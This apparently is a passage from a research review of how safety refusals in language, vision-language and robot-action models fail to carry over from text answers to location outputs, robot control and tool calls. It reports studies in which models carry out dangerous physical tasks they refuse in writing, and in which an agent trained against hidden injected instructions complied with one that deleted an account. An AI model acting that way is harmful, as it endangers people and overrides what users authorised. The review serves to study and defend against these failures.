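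Before robot training, a linear probe scored almost 1 at detecting harmful intent. The score fell by 0.27 for implied harm and 0.14 for blunt harm from Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT, and by 0.20 and 0.03, respectively, from PaliGemma to π0.5. Robot training therefore made harmful intent harder to detect, at least for a linear probe.

This is evidence of some loss, but it doesn't show that finetuning removed refusals, because the two language models appear to be base versions, which don't refuse consistently. A classifier that only counted words also scored at least 0.97, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary rather than any grasp of harm. Both robot policies had been finetuned on LIBERO's simulated tasks, and such narrow data may have caused part of the fall.

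π0.5 ignored the reasons when it acted. It completed 97.1% of tasks with a harmless reason and 95.4% with a blunt harmful one. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of its 560 trials with a reason attached, harmless or harmful, because it couldn't cope with the extra sentence. A test with only harmful instructions would have made it look perfectly safe.

*Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) tested three other policies for a reaction to visible danger by showing them videos of household accidents. When the harm appeared, activations changed sharply in the vision and language parts and less in the action part. Controlling for movement and changes in appearance removed about two-thirds of the effect, so most of it may not have been a response to danger. The policies' first movements usually went towards the harm, but the study didn't compare them with movements in calm scenes, so this doesn't show that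 the policies had detected the danger and moved towards it anyway.

Better evidence of lost refusals comes from an earlier stage, when a language model is trained to accept images. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the chat model Vicuna with LLaVA, a version of Vicuna finetuned on conversations about pictures. Compliance with harmful text requests rose from 9.5% to 26.5%, and was still 22.5% when the researchers retrained LLaVA without the harmful examples in its data. A robot policy built on such a model would already have weakened refusals before any training on robot demonstrations.

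### Refusing in words but not in actions

A model can also refuse harmful requests in text but comply when asked for another kind of output. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues tested this in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) with 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair shared an image and a question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a point or box marking a location in the image. A robot could use that location directly as a target. One question asked which object to put on a conveyor belt so that it would roll off and injure someone.

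On average, five models refused 62.9% of directly harmful requests when answering in text and 19.4% when asked to give a location. The rates were 75.9% and 16.7% for requests that relied on social stereotypes, and 43.8% and 12.7% for dangerous physical situations. The gaps ranged from 31 to 59 percentage points. One model, VisionReasoner, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype requests, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but it gave a location in over 99% of cases.

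Since the same weights produced both answers, a general loss of refusal can't explain the gap. The researchers then finetuned Qwen3-VL-8B with refusals in only one of the two forms:

| Refusals in the training data | Direct harm, text | Direct harm, location | Physical danger, text | Physical danger, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.0% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| Text requests only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 63.4% | 3.0% |
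| Location requests only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 84.8% | 71.3% |

Training on refusals of text requests did not improve refusals of location requests, whereas training on refusals of location requests improved both. It also improved refusals of physically dangerous requests, which were absent from the training data. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the text version was trained on 20 refusals and the location version on 100. The location version also refused 55.0% of harmless requests on a separate test, up from 15.3%.

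The drop from 9.7% to 1.8% may be a case of benign finetuning eroding safety. Besides the refusals, the training mixture contained over 1,500 ordinary requests to locate objects, and the model learned to answer all of them. If so, a model can keep refusing in text, fail to extend those refusals to requests for locations, and lose the few location refusals it already had through training on harmless data.

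Models that nobody has finetuned for robots also refuse unsafe requests less often when they control a robot than when they answer in text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading general-purpose models on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for written instructions, but 19% when they steered a simulated robot's grippers themselves. Six of the models also controlled a real robot in this way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

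Not recognising the objects explains only some of these failures. When the models were given a list of the objects and asked in text for a plan to control the robot, they refused 82% of requests involving the burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a power bank in water. When they were given the same list while controlling the robot, they refused none. In the 174 real trials where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. The models seem not to have considered the danger while controlling the robot.

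Chang and colleagues found a similar contrast in twelve models. When asked whether an instruction was risky, ten of them classified it as risky in more than 87% of the dangerous scenes. Only two refused more than 70% of the time when they controlled the robot. Part of this gap comes from the question itself, which prompts a model to check for risk.

The same problem arises when language models use software tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all eight models it tested refused less when they could act through a tool, and that their refusal rates in chat were a poor guide to how they would act. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found that refusal in text did not reliably carry over to tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) report that 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. Training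 on plain-text refusals reduced harmful calls in some of their models, so refusal in text sometimes partly carries over to tool calls.

If the backbone's safety behaviour did not extend to physical actions, that would be enough to produce HazardArena's results, even if robot training had destroyed nothing. If a policy's backbone never learned to refuse, that alone would explain its results. In either case, protecting the backbone during robot training would not make the robot refuse dangerous tasks. The robot would still need an outside check or training on refusals expressed as actions.

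### Whether refusal training suits actions

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that no amount of refusal training will make actions safe. Instructions for a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them. Deleting an account is harmful only if the user didn't authorise it. If $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that an action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted, the action oversteps when

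$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

They say that training can teach the model only surface cues that correlate with overstepping, because $A$ is missing from the text it reads. They propose having a separate program check every action against the permissions granted.

They base this position on two testable claims. The first is that safety training can make an agent less safe. In their example, developers trained an agent to resist instructions hidden in the material it reads. When the hidden instruction was to delete an account as part of a software test, the original model refused, but the trained model complied in 78% of attacks of this kind. The second claim is that no training on inputs and outputs can teach a model to act safely.

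The second claim is too strong for many physical dangers, because the input often contains evidence of the harm. For example, a camera image can show both the fork and the socket. Human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82% of Karne and Balaji's instructions that only implied it. Refusal demonstrations nearly eliminated π0's successes on dangerous tasks without reducing its success on harmless ones. Shayegani and colleagues' location refusals also carried over to a kind of danger that was absent from training.

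The argument is stronger when an action's safety depends on permission. Throwing away a ring is harmless if its owner wants it gone, but a picture of a ring and a bin can't show whether the owner does. This may be why HazardArena's judge missed every property hazard. The policies' mistakes on similar-looking scenes also fit the prediction about surface cues. But Li and Zhao rely on three studies, all their own, which concern hidden instructions and excessive permissions rather than openly dangerous requests.

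A robot may also need to stop partway through a task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a policy trained not to do it. This resembles writing the start of a harmful answer for a chatbot to continue. Some policies that never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start did so in every trial when they took over midway. A policy trained to return to its resting position, as in *HazardArena*, finished the forbidden task in 11.6% of trials and caused a physical incident, such as dropping an object, in 4.1%.

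The paper's own method trains the policy to hold still at every point in a forbidden task while it continues to practise permitted ones. This cut completion of forbidden tasks to 1.3%, with no recorded incidents. Without the practice, success on permitted tasks fell to zero. The method covers only tasks that a developer has chosen to forbid in advance, so it does not teach a robot to recognise new dangers.
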